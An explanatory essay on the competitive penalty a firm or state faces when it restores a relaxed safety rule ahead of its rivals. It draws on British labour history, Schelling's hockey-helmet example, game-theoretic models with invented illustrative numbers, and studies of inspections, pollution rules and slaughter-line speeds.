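# The competitive cost of restoring relaxed safety standards alone

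## What is the argument that no one can afford to restore a safety rule first?

In 1915 British trade unions agreed to suspend many of their workshop rules, including limits on overtime, night work and Sunday work, so that factories could make more munitions. Ministers promised that the rules would return after the war. It took an Act of Parliament in 1919 to bring them back.

One MP asked why a statute was necessary when the rules had rested on custom before the war. The Minister of Labour, Sir Robert Horne, replied that the government had given a pledge and had no other way to compel restoration, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Many of the suspended rules only settled which workers could do which jobs. Others protected health, and Thomas Inskip, another MP, told the House that the customs served in many cases to "procure safety for the worker".

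Wars, epidemics and commercial races can lead a whole industry to loosen its safety rules at once. A *relaxation* is a suspension or loosening of a safety rule that applies to all or most competitors in an industry. A *restoration* is a return to the earlier rule, or to one equally strict. Industries are sometimes slow to restore a rule even when many of their members want it back. One explanation is that whoever restores it first suffers a *competitive penalty*, which is the profit, market share or trade that a restorer loses because its rivals have not restored the rule.

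### The four premises

The argument depends on four claims about a firm that is thinking of going back to the strict rule:

1. The strict rule costs more to follow than the relaxed one.
2. The firm cannot pass the extra cost on to its buyers.
3. Its rivals will not follow soon.
4. The resulting loss is larger than what the firm gains from being safer.

If all four are true, a self-interested firm keeps the relaxed rule, even if it would prefer strict rules across the whole industry. If any one is false, the conclusion does not follow.

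Suppose a firm sells 100,000 tools a year at £10 each and makes 50p on each one. The strict rule would add 30p to the cost of a tool. If every toolmaker restored the rule together, and the price rose to £10.30 without hurting sales, the firm would still make 50p a tool. If it restores the rule alone, the price stays at £10, its margin drops to 20p, and it earns £30,000 a year less. This loss is the competitive penalty. If fewer accidents save the firm £10,000 a year, restoring the rule alone still leaves it £20,000 a year worse off than keeping the relaxed rule.

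How much the firm loses depends largely on how quickly its rivals follow. If they follow within a month, the firm loses less than £2,000 and then saves £10,000 a year permanently. If they take two years, it loses £40,000 and needs another four years to recover the money. If they never follow, the firm never recovers its losses.

The extra cost may also be smaller than employers assume. James O'Grady, a union official and MP, told the Commons in 1919 that workers in one industry had shown they could raise output by 25 per cent even though their hours had fallen. He did not name the industry and had a side in the dispute, so this is weak evidence. It is still relevant, because if higher output covers the cost of shorter hours, the firm that restores them first is not at a competitive disadvantage.

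Whether a firm can pass costs on depends on what it sells, and aluminium is close to the worst case. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of firms that lobby for climate regulation, Kennard notes that the London Metal Exchange sets the metal's price daily and that producers have to accept it. Energy makes up about 20 per cent of their production costs, so a smelter that pays more for power than its foreign rivals earns less. By some estimates, European output fell by as much as 40 per cent after the European Union introduced carbon trading, although Kennard takes that figure from a metals industry association, which had reason to stress the damage. A firm with a distinctive product and loyal customers has more room to raise its price.

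Much of the gain from being safer often goes to people other than the firm. Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, an 1864 debate on child labour, includes an inspector's account of the Staffordshire potteries, where boys carried ware to and from the workers who dipped it in lead glaze. Nearly all the boys he found doing this work had felt its effects. A pottery owner who took boys off the work would have paid the whole cost, while the boys would have received most of the benefit.

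### Why going back can cost more than never having relaxed

A firm that keeps a strict safety rule while others relax it will probably lose some business to cheaper rivals, but it will have promised its customers only what it can deliver under that rule. A firm that also relaxed the rule has quoted prices, agreed to delivery dates and signed contracts that assume the relaxed rule. To restore the strict rule, it has to abandon those terms while its competitors still offer them.

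One example comes from shipping during the COVID-19 pandemic, when travel restrictions kept hundreds of thousands of seafarers on board long after their employment agreements ran out. In December 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, warned that some charterers (the companies that hire ships to carry cargo) were demanding "no crew change" clauses. These barred any change of crew while the charterer's cargo was on board. A shipowner who wanted to return to normal crew rotation could refuse the clause and risk losing the business to an owner who would sign, or accept it and later break the contract. IMO's Secretary-General appealed to all charterers to stop asking for the clause and to all owners to reject it.

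A different contract could remove part of the problem. BIMCO's *COVID-19 Crew Change Clause for Time Charter Parties 2020* (2020), a model text from an international shipping association, let the owner divert a ship for a crew change without breaching the contract or owing damages. The owner still had to give notice and respect the charterer's interests, and the clause only helped an owner whose charterer agreed to include it.

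Sidney Webb, the socialist writer and historian of trade unionism, argued during the war that restoring the conditions of July 1914 in Britain's workshops would be impossible, and that the real choice was between a sham restoration and an entirely new settlement. The Spectator (1917), reviewing his book, called him "far too suspicious" of officials. But Horne conceded in 1919 that some factories had opened during the war and so had no pre-war practice to return to.

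Most of these added costs are temporary. When a contract expires, the firm can quote a higher price or a later delivery date on the next one. After that, it faces only the ordinary competitive disadvantage, which lasts as long as its rivals stay lax.

### From firms to states

Governments face a similar problem when their industries compete abroad. In a nineteenth-century Commons debate on factory hours, also recorded in Hansard, a speaker argued that a shorter day would take away one-sixth of the labour, which would be equivalent to a tax of 2d. on every pound of raw cotton. The House had recently heard complaints about a tax of 5/16 of a penny, less than a sixth as much. He said that England sold two-thirds or more of its manufactures abroad, and that capital and industry would move to Saxony, Switzerland and the United States, where factories were springing up.

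The same worry came up in 1919. John Remer, an employer and MP, supported the bill to restore the workshop rules but called foreign conditions "the only fly in the ointment", because manufacturers abroad would not have to follow those rules. He wanted the government to protect British manufacturers and to press the labour clauses of the peace treaty in Paris. Protection can shelter a firm's sales at home but not its sales abroad, whereas a common standard would help with both. James Seddon, who also backed the bill, feared that restoring the old practices in full would leave Britain a long way behind, and he named the United States and Japan as the rivals to watch.

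How much a state has to worry about restoring a safety rule first depends on the industry. Genovese (2019) argues that high pollution costs do not by themselves turn a sector against a climate agreement, but are more likely to do so where the sector is heavily exposed to trade, because its firms are less able to absorb the costs. By the same logic, a strict rule for bakeries should lose them almost no business to foreign competitors, because they sell locally.

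The big difference between firms and states is that firms in one country have an authority above them. Parliament could bind every employer in Britain, but nobody could bind Britain, the United States and Japan in the same way. A treaty between them would have needed each country's consent, and each would then have had to enforce it against its own firms.

So there are three ways to bring a rule back:

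- *Unilateral restoration* is restoration by one firm or state while its rivals keep the relaxed rule.
- *Mandated restoration* is restoration that an authority imposes on all competitors within its reach.
- *Coordinated restoration* is restoration that competitors agree to carry out together, by treaty, pledge or conditional promise.

The same measure can be mandated at one level and unilateral at another. The 1919 Act was a mandated restoration for a British toolmaker worried about domestic competitors, but a unilateral one for a toolmaker worried about American competitors. Even when parties agree to restore a rule together, each may still gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Game theory gives a precise account of when that happens.

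### Telling this explanation from its rivals

Emergency exemptions can outlast the emergency for reasons other than the competitive disadvantage of restoring a rule alone. Firms lobby to keep rules that suit them, or have invested in plant that is profitable only under the relaxed rule. People forget how the old rule worked, and agencies set up for the crisis try to preserve themselves. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, adds lasting laws and court precedents and, above all, a lasting change in public attitudes. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, described how the value of a favourable government scheme gets built into the price of the assets that benefit from it, so that people in the industry end up earning only normal returns but would lose heavily if the scheme ended. Owners in that position have good reason to fight a strict rule even if it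 binds all their competitors. This suggests that a firm's response to a rule binding everyone could indicate its motive, since it would welcome the rule if only the competitive disadvantage were holding it back and oppose the rule if it simply preferred the lax one.

The Staffordshire pottery manufacturers come close to passing this test. They were asking for a new rule rather than the return of an old one, but they faced the same competitive problem. In a memorial to the government, they described how early employment harmed children and said no voluntary agreement could prevent it because only some employers would join. They asked for an official inquiry into remedies. Charles Adderley, an MP with pottery manufacturers among his constituents, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

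But the manufacturers disliked the government's bill. It extended the half-time system of the Factory Acts, which let children start work at eight if they also went to school. The manufacturers wanted a stricter rule barring children under ten from the potteries, while several of their supporters in the Commons wanted the weaker schooling rules of the Mines Act. School inspectors had reported that those rules had little effect, and one called them "a complete failure" in Staffordshire and Shropshire. The potters' support for a common rule therefore looks real, but they wanted a rule of their own choosing. Cloth finishers in Bradford, Belfast, Dundee and Leeds objected to being covered by the bill at all, mostly arguing that their trade did no harm.

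A firm that resists a safety rule only because it fears losing business to rivals should accept a rule that binds them too. Cotton manufacturers in the early 1830s seem to fail this test. *Creative accounting in the British Industrial Revolution* describes how they used accounting to resist a ten-hour limit, which set back the campaign for one. The limit would have applied to all British mills, so domestic competition cannot explain their opposition, but competition from foreign mills, such as those in Saxony, might. A firm that sells mainly abroad can oppose a national rule and still be willing to accept an international one. Opposition is therefore much better evidence that a firm has other motives when the proposed rule would cover all its rivals.

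Support for a rule can mislead too, because a firm may back a costly rule if it costs competitors more. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), a post on the blog Jane Takes On History, summarises economist Howard Marvel's argument that owners of large steam-powered mills favoured the Factory Act of 1833 for this reason. Smaller water-powered mills lost working time to droughts and floods and relied on long hours of child labour to make it up. Marvel found that the smaller mills received a disproportionate share of the penalties, but he was unsure whether this was because of the large mill owners' influence or because the smaller mills committed more offences.

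Kennard has more systematic evidence from lobbying on the climate bill that the US House passed in 2009. Firms were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors faced high adjustment costs. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, was a prominent supporter. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, threatened to move to Mexico. Because the bill would have favoured Alcoa over competitors like Noranda, Alcoa's support is very weak evidence that it felt trapped. Support from Noranda would have been strong evidence, since it could expect no advantage from the bill except that others would have to comply as well.

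Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue in *How foes become allies* that businesses can move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. Kennard describes such a change at Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility. Xcel and other local utilities opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004. Xcel then found that the standard burdened its biggest competitors far more, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. A firm's first reaction to a proposal may reflect a bad guess about costs more than a settled preference.

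The British employers of 1919 are hard to classify on this test. Their representatives agreed to the bill, as firms caught by the competitive penalty would, but they had also given their word and faced unions ready to strike. The Labour MP J. R. Clynes told the House that legislation was needed because the unions did not trust employers to restore the old conditions without it.

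## How does the trap work, and what would release a firm from it?

In 1969 Teddy Green, an ice hockey player with the Boston Bruins, suffered a brain injury when a stick hit him in the head. Another player told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used the remark to introduce the problem that people often fail to do separately what they would all accept doing together.

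Newsweek reported several reasons why hockey players didn't wear helmets. Many believed a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, which is hockey's version of the competitive penalty. Others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Schelling pointed out that requiring helmets can address these motives too, because a player who chooses to wear one may look cowardly, but a baseball batter doesn't look timid wearing a helmet his league requires.

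Schelling meant the helmets as an illustration and collected no data on them. He told Steelman (2005, *Thomas Schelling*) that he always looked for something to make a first paragraph interesting and had happened to notice the injury. According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but the column cites no source.

Later events fit the story only in part. The National Hockey League (NHL) made helmets compulsory in 1979, but players who had signed a professional contract before 1 June that year could sign a waiver and play without one. According to The Hockey News, about 30 per cent of players wore no helmet in the season before the rule, so about 70 per cent chose to wear one. If helmets had put every player at a serious disadvantage, hardly anyone would have made that choice. Some of the rest seem to have simply preferred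 to play without one. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, quotes Doug Wilson of the Chicago Blackhawks, who wore a helmet after some concussions, gave it up as soon as he could, and thought he played better without it.

The last player without a helmet, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997, according to theScore's *This Day in Hockey History* (2014). The league has now applied the same kind of rule to cut-resistant neck protection, which only players who debut in the 2026–27 season or later have to wear (NHL, 2025). Such a rule covers everyone only once the exempt players have retired, which took 18 years with helmets. It would work much less well for factories or shipping lines, which can last far longer than a hockey career. In the meantime, new firms would bear a cost that their established rivals did not.

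### Ten firms and a strict rule

Schelling plotted the payoff from each choice against the number of other people who show restraint. This gives two curves, one for people who show restraint themselves and one for people who do not. He assumed at first that everyone is in the same position, so the payoffs depend on how many others show restraint and not on which ones.

The example below uses his method with made-up numbers, so it can show how the argument works but not how large the effect is in any real industry.

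Ten firms each sell 100 units a year at a price of 10. Under the relaxed rule a unit costs 9 to make, so each firm earns 100. The strict rule adds 0.50 to the cost of a unit and slows deliveries. It also makes serious accidents less likely, and a serious accident at one firm could lead the government to shut down the whole industry. By reducing this risk, each firm that restores the rule adds 3 to the expected profit of every firm, including itself.

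- If one firm restores the rule alone, the price stays at 10 and it sells only 80 units. It earns 80 × 0.50 + 3 = 43.
- If all ten restore it, the price rises to 10.40 and each sells 98 units. Each earns 98 × 0.90 + 30 = 118.2.
- If nine restore it and one does not, the laggard can deliver faster than the others and sells 116 units at 10.40. It earns 116 × 1.40 + 27 = 189.4.

These figures cover only the two extremes, where either none or all of a firm's nine rivals have restored the rule. The simplest way to fill in the middle is to assume that profits change by the same amount each time another firm restores it:

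| Rivals that have restored the rule | Profit from restoring it | Profit from staying lax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 129.8 |
| 6 | 93.1 | 159.6 |
| 7 | 101.5 | 169.5 |
| 8 | 109.8 | 179.5 |
| 9 | 118.2 | 189.4 |

The firms are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. In every row, a firm earns more by staying lax, whatever the others do, but if all stay lax, each earns 100 instead of the 118.2 it would earn if all were strict.

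The firms gain from restoring the rule together only because it makes a shutdown less likely. Their profit from sales falls from 100 to 88.2. If each firm that restored the rule added 1 to everyone's profit instead of 3, all ten would earn 98.2 under the strict rule. They would be better off under the relaxed one, so they would oppose even a law that bound all of them. The public might still want the law, since these figures exclude the harm that accidents do to workers or neighbours.

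Schelling also asked how many people have to show restraint together before they are better off than if nobody did, a number he called *k*. In the example, *k* is eight. A group of seven restorers would earn 93.1 each, less than the 100 they earned when everyone was lax, while a group of eight would earn 101.5 each. The two firms that stayed lax would earn 179.5 each, which the eight might resent even though they would be better off than before.

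Schelling divided problems of this kind into two classes. In one, the better outcome sustains itself once people reach it or confidently expect it. In the other, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, somebody always has a reason to leave the better outcome, so maintaining it requires coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. The remedy for a relaxed safety rule depends on which class of problem the industry faces.

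### How large a fine has to be

When its nine rivals have all restored the rule, a firm gains 189.4 − 118.2 = 71.2 by staying lax. To remove the temptation, an authority has to make the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) larger than that. If inspectors catch one lax firm in four, the fine has to be more than 71.2 ÷ 0.25, or about 285, which is nearly three times what a firm earned in a year under the relaxed rule. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 712. A firm of this size might be unable to pay that much, in which case only better inspection would make the rule work.

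A fine that is slightly too small can be worse for the firms than no fine. In this example, the temptation to stay lax grows as more firms restore the rule, from 57 when none of a firm's rivals have done so to 71.2 when all of them have. Suppose the expected fine is 65. Six firms restore the rule, but the temptation then exceeds the expected fine, so the other four stay lax and risk it. The six earn about 85 each and the four about 95 each after the expected fine, so every firm is worse off than when they were all lax.

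With a large enough fine, every firm restores the rule, nobody pays the fine, and each earns 118.2. A firm in this position should therefore vote for a fine on itself, but people do not always see this. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) describe an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma could vote to fine anyone who defected while their partner cooperated. Only about half of the groups voted for the fine, though those that did earned more.

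### When agreeing on a date is enough

Suppose a firm stays lax after its rivals have restored the rule, and it loses half its sales because customers refuse to buy from it or ports turn its goods away. It sells 58 units instead of 116 and earns 58 × 1.40 + 27 = 108.2. This is 10 less than it would earn by restoring the rule, so it no longer wants to be the last firm to do so. The refusals have to be fairly widespread, because staying lax remains more profitable unless the firm loses more than about 44 per cent of its sales. If it lost only 40 per cent, it would still earn 124.4 and stay lax.

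Customers can refuse a lax supplier only if they can buy from a strict one. So when no firm has restored the rule, lax firms still earn 100 and a lone restorer still earns 43. This is an *assurance game*, where each party prefers to be strict if enough others are, and lax otherwise. The game has two stable outcomes, every firm lax or every firm strict, and all the firms prefer the second. But an industry that starts out lax can stay lax for a long time, because each firm is waiting for the others to restore the rule.

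A joint start date can solve this problem. If every firm believes that the other nine will restore the rule on 1 January, each does best by restoring it then too, so no fines are needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same date would achieve nothing, because a firm that believed the others would keep to it would have even more reason to stay lax.

But the firms have to believe each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise is weak evidence of what someone will do if they would want you to believe it whether or not they planned to keep it. In the example, a firm that secretly plans to stay lax earns 100 if its rivals stay lax too, and 108.2 if it persuades them all to restore the rule, so it would promise to restore the rule whatever it planned to do. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested Aumann's argument in two-player games.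 Without communication, players tended to settle on the worse outcome. Talking beforehand moved them towards the better one, but how much it helped depended on the payoffs, and the results supported Aumann's argument.

Firms can make a start date more credible by taking steps that would be expensive to reverse, such as hiring the extra staff or signing contracts with later delivery dates. Tougher customers would also help. If the only firm to stay lax lost more than about 55 per cent of its sales, it would earn less than 100. A firm that planned to stay lax would then want its rivals to stay lax too, and would have no reason to trick them into restoring the rule.

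Barrett and Dannenberg compared a prisoner's dilemma with a kind of assurance game, using students in Germany who played for small sums in groups of five. Each group played 20 rounds, voting on which game to play before each block of five. In both games a player could pay to contribute to a common benefit. Everyone shared the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, while only contributors received it in the assurance game.

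In one version of the experiment, the assurance game carried an extra cost, so that full cooperation paid each player 8 a round, compared with 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. All 20 groups chose the prisoner's dilemma at first. In the groups that played it, the share of players contributing fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. Groups that switched to the assurance game were all contributing fully by the end of each five-round phase. Ten groups never tried it. They seem to have held out for the theoretical payoff of 10, although they could probably have earned 8 by switching.

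This is encouraging for joint start dates, but the students had information that firms may lack. They could see how everyone in the group had voted, and a vote for the assurance game was a fairly clear sign that a player meant to contribute.

### Tipping

In an assurance game, not every firm has to be persuaded. If half of a lone laggard's sales are refused, and the middle of the range is filled in as before, a firm with seven strict rivals earns 101.5 by restoring the rule and 106.4 by staying lax. With eight strict rivals, it earns 109.8 by restoring the rule and 107.3 by staying lax. So once eight firms have restored the rule, the last two follow without further pressure. The eight must keep the rule until the ninth joins, because until then each would earn more by relaxing it again.

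In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) use the term *tipping set* for a group that can bring everyone else along in this way, and show that it can be very small. In one of their examples, which has ten players, switching is worth more to a player the more others have already switched. The first player will switch if one other has, the second if two others have, and so on. If the tenth player switches, the first follows, then the second, until all ten have switched. If the tenth then switches back, the process runs in reverse.

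The tenth player has the most to lose. It earns 9.1 by holding out and only 9 after everyone has switched, so somebody has to pay or compel it to go first. Still, a regulator would have to change one player's choice instead of ten. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that subsidies or penalties aimed at a tipping set could move a whole industry. They also show, in a simplified case, that the best candidates are the players whose choices most affect everyone else's payoffs. For a safety rule, these might be the largest firms, or the ones that set delivery times for everybody.

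Unleaded petrol spread in roughly this way. The United States adopted it first and paid much of the cost of redesigning engines and refineries, which made it cheaper for other countries to follow. Germany adopted it before Italy. Heal and Kunreuther write that German tourists who drove to Italy brought valuable business, so many parts of Italy sold unleaded petrol before the law required it. A safety rule that mainly adds to labour costs, such as a limit on working hours, is less likely to spread this way, because one firm's shorter hours do not make them cheaper for the next firm.

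### Firms that meet again every year

In the analysis so far, each firm chooses only once. Real firms compete year after year and can respond to what their rivals did last time, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the ten firms all restore the rule and agree that if any of them cheats, the rest will go back to the relaxed rule for good. A firm that cheats gains 71.2 in the first year. After that it loses 18.2 every year, because everyone earns 100 instead of 118.2. It takes almost four years for the losses to cancel out the gain, so cheating is profitable only for a firm that discounts future profits by more than about 26 per cent a year. If rivals take two years to notice the cheating, the threat deters only firms with a discount rate below about 12 per cent.

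The threat may also be hard to believe. If one firm cheats, the other nine still earn 109.8 each, more than the 100 they would earn by carrying out the threat, so the cheat may reasonably expect them to put up with it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain in a similar way why countries find it easier to cooperate on trade than on problems like climate change. A country can respond to a tariff with a tariff of its own that hurts only the offender, but responding to a polluter by polluting more hurts everyone.

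Another option is to restore the rule in small steps. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) suggest in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that people may cooperate more readily if they can commit a little at a time, because nobody then risks giving much more than the others. Ten firms could each accept a tenth of the extra cost, check that the others had done the same, and move on to the next tenth. If the others did not follow, a firm would lose far less than the 57 it would lose by restoring the whole rule alone. This works only if the rule can be divided. A limit on working hours can come down by half an hour at a time, but a requirement to carry a lifeboat cannot be introduced in steps.

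All of these arrangements depend on firms having future gains to protect, so they would be much weaker in a race that one firm might win outright, as some models of competition between AI developers assume.

### Unequal firms and outsiders

The ten firms in the example are identical, which makes agreement easier than it would usually be. If three of them instead had old equipment, the strict rule might add 0.80 to their unit costs rather than 0.50. Each of the three would then earn 98 × 0.60 + 30 = 88.8 if all ten restored the rule. That is less than the 100 they earned when everyone was lax, so they would have no reason to agree. The other seven could not go ahead without them, because they would earn only 93.1 each.

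If all ten firms restored the rule, the seven would gain 18.2 each and the three would lose 11.2 each. The seven could cover those losses by paying 4.8 each, which would leave no firm worse off, but each of the three would have a reason to exaggerate its costs. The alternative is to impose the rule and let the three bear the loss. A firm that opposes a rule binding all its rivals may still have been trapped, because a firm with old equipment may fear restoring the rule alone and also lose money when everyone restores it.

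Firms outside the agreement can do the same damage. With two lax outsiders, the eight firms inside it earn 101.5 each and the agreement is just worth keeping, but with three it no longer is. Schelling gave the example of whaling ships that agree to limit their catch. If enough other ships go on hunting without limit, the restrained whalers can't make themselves better off by holding back, however many of them there are. The outcome then depends on the number of ships outside the agreement, and new ones may keep arriving. The same could happen in any industry that lax firms can easily enter.

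An agreement can make it costly to stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans its members from trading certain ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, this created a tipping point, a level of membership beyond which the remaining countries would want to join too, and the treaty's minimum number of members was set with that point in mind. They cite Wagner's finding that, because of the trade restriction, early members made other countries more likely to join. They see a similar pattern in the treaty against oil pollution from ships, which benefited from coastal states' interest in keeping substandard tankers out of their ports.

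Trade penalties are riskier when the outsiders can retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that retaliation makes the countries more likely to remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Even when penalties create an assurance game, everyone may settle on the worse outcome. In their experiment, groups tried to link trade to a common benefit less often when the link needed enough votes to take effect than when a single player could start it, but their attempts were more likely to succeed and they did better overall.

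## How large is the penalty for being stricter than one's rivals?

In the ten-firm example, a firm that restored the rule alone lost more than half its profit, but the numbers were invented. Measuring the loss in a real industry is hard because the firms that choose to be stricter than their rivals are probably the ones that lose the least. The best evidence comes from firms that had to be stricter because an inspector happened to visit them or their county had tougher rules.

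### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces in the same industries and regions that the agency had not chosen. All were single-plant firms.

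Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the team counted insurance claims because employers' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not.

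The inspected firms do not seem to have lost business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of them had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimates for growth were also close to zero:

| Effect of an inspection on | Best estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
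| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The interval for employment rules out a large loss of jobs, but the one for sales includes a fall of 8 per cent. The study also did not measure profit. The toolmaker in the first section lost more than half his margin when he alone restored a rule, but he sold as many tools as before. Data like these, on sales, staff and payroll, would not have shown his loss.

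The inspected firms' injury insurance claims averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26 per cent cut was worth about $6,600 a year. Levine put the full saving at $98,000 to $197,000 over five years by adding indirect costs, such as lost production and training replacements. Most of that total depends on a survey in which 56 per cent of executives told the insurer Liberty Mutual that every dollar of direct cost brought two to five dollars of indirect cost. The direct saving is a much more reliable figure, and at about 0.3 per cent of the average firm's payroll, it might pay for machine guards but not for a shorter working day.

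An inspected firm was in some ways like a firm that restores a rule alone, since most of its rivals were not inspected. But those rivals were subject to the same rules, and many presumably followed most of them. The study is good evidence that a firm can go from partial to fuller compliance with ordinary workplace rules without losing much. It provides little evidence about the effect of a rule that limits how much a firm can produce.

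### Stricter air rules for some counties

American air pollution law sets stricter rules for plants in counties that fail federal air standards. These plants compete with plants elsewhere that make the same product under looser rules, so their position is close to that of a firm that restores a safety standard alone.

In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) analysed nearly 1.2 million observations of plants from 1972 to 1993. They found that, among polluting plants that stayed open, stricter rules were associated with a drop of about 2.6 per cent in total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

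That figure leaves out plants that closed. It also overstates some plants' productivity, because output is measured in dollars and a plant that raises its prices seems to produce more. The estimated drop after correcting for both problems was 4.8 per cent. The correction for prices suggests that some plants passed part of the cost on to buyers, contrary to the argument's second premise.

A 4.8 per cent drop in productivity means each unit costs about 5 per cent more to make. For the toolmaker, who spends £9.50 on a tool and sells it for £10, that is an extra 48p, nearly all of his 50p margin. A rival who could make the same tool for £8 would lose only a fifth of his margin. Greenstone and colleagues put the total cost at about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 per cent of manufacturing profits. That is a share of the whole sector's profits, so the regulated polluters must have lost a larger share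 of their own, unless they were unusually profitable.

The results were not all bad for the plants. Rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise productivity, especially at refineries.

These estimates probably overstate what a typical workplace safety rule would cost. A factory that cleans up its smoke gets very little of the benefit, while one that prevents accidents pays less in claims and loses less production. A firm restoring an old rule may also still have the equipment and know-how to follow it.

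Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider literature in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, but that the effects are small relative to general trends in production. This is only mildly reassuring for a single firm, because a loss can be small next to a recession or a change in demand and still be larger than what the firm gains from being strict. Dechezleprêtre and Sato also found that regulation leads firms to invent cleaner technology, but that the benefits do not seem to outweigh the costs for the regulated firms.

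The European carbon market cut emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on firms' economic performance were either insignificant or positive, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*. These findings are hard to reconcile with the metals industry's claims about aluminium, though an average across many industries can hide heavy losses in one. Firms also received most of their permits free in those years, so the result may not apply to a rule whose full cost they have to pay.

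### Two relaxations on American slaughter lines

Line speed in slaughterhouses is a harder test, because a speed limit directly restricts output. The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) sets the limits so that its inspectors can check every carcass. Unions want to keep the limits because they believe faster lines injure more workers. FSIS relaxed the limit for some chicken plants during the pandemic, but it had already relaxed the limit for pork plants for reasons unrelated to any emergency.

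Chicken plants were limited to 140 birds a minute until FSIS began granting waivers in 2017. In April 2020 it let a group of plants run at 175. It had stopped taking new requests in March, with applications still under review, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*. The pandemic may have affected the timing of the April waivers, but the policy predated it.

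The faster speeds outlasted the pandemic. Headlines in the National Chicken Council's *Washington Report*, an industry newsletter, show that USDA closed the old waiver programme in 2023, replaced it with one-year "modified" waivers, and extended those in 2024. In March 2025 USDA extended them again and stopped requiring plants to submit worker safety data.

The council's president, Harrison Kircher, said at the time that the waivers left plants without them at a "competitive disadvantage", according to DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025). He was describing the competitive penalty, since a plant with a waiver could run 25 per cent faster. Holding every plant to 140 would have removed the disadvantage just as well as letting every plant run at 175, but the council wanted 175. Its stated reason was foreign competition, and it complained in the National Chicken Council's *FSIS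 line speed proposed rule publishes in Federal Register* (2026) that other countries run their lines faster. It may also have preferred faster lines.

For pork the limit was 1,106 hogs an hour. FSIS exempted five plants in a pilot project that began in 1997, and a 2019 rule removed the limit for any plant that joined a new inspection system. The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued, and in March 2021 a federal court struck down this part of the rule. According to FSIS's *Special Alert Constituent Update* (2021), the court did so because the agency had asked the public about worker safety and then ignored the answers. The limit returned on 30 June 2021. This restoration was mandated, although the court had ruled on FSIS's procedure and not on whether fast lines were dangerous.

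### What the pork industry expected to lose

*Economic Impact of the Recent District Court Ruling Regarding Line Speeds*, by the economist Dermot Hayes, forecast the economic damage from restoring the limit before it came back. The report names no funder. The National Pork Producers Council, which represents hog farmers, publicised its figures while urging USDA to step in, according to Drovers' *Misguided Ruling Could Upend the Lives of Many Hog Farmers, Sorenson Says*. Hayes also relied on information from managers at the affected plants, who had reason to want a large estimate.

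Six plants were running above the limit, at about 1,225 to 1,450 hogs an hour, and together they slaughtered 560,675 hogs a week. Hayes calculated that the limit would cut this by about 100,600. Overtime and Saturday shifts would recover nearly 30,000, leaving a loss of 70,926 a week. That was 2.5 per cent of national capacity, but almost 13 per cent of the six plants' output.

Hayes then estimated the loss of income. In late 2019, when plants were about as full as he expected them to be after the ruling, hogs sold on the spot market fetched $10.70 per hundred pounds less than the average price. He applied that gap to 15 per cent of the 23.9 million hogs that farmers had sold the previous autumn, at 217 pounds each, and got $83.2 million. He based the 15 per cent on conversations with industry experts. If he had used 5 per cent, his estimate would have been about $28 million.

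The line speeds are also open to question. In 2019 USDA reported that lines at the five pilot plants averaged only 1,099 hogs an hour, compared with 977 at plants subject to the speed limit, according to Food Manufacturing's *Pork Slaughter Rule Changes Give Plants More Responsibility*. Slowing from 1,099 to 977 would cut output by 11 per cent, whereas Hayes's figures imply a cut of 18 per cent before overtime.

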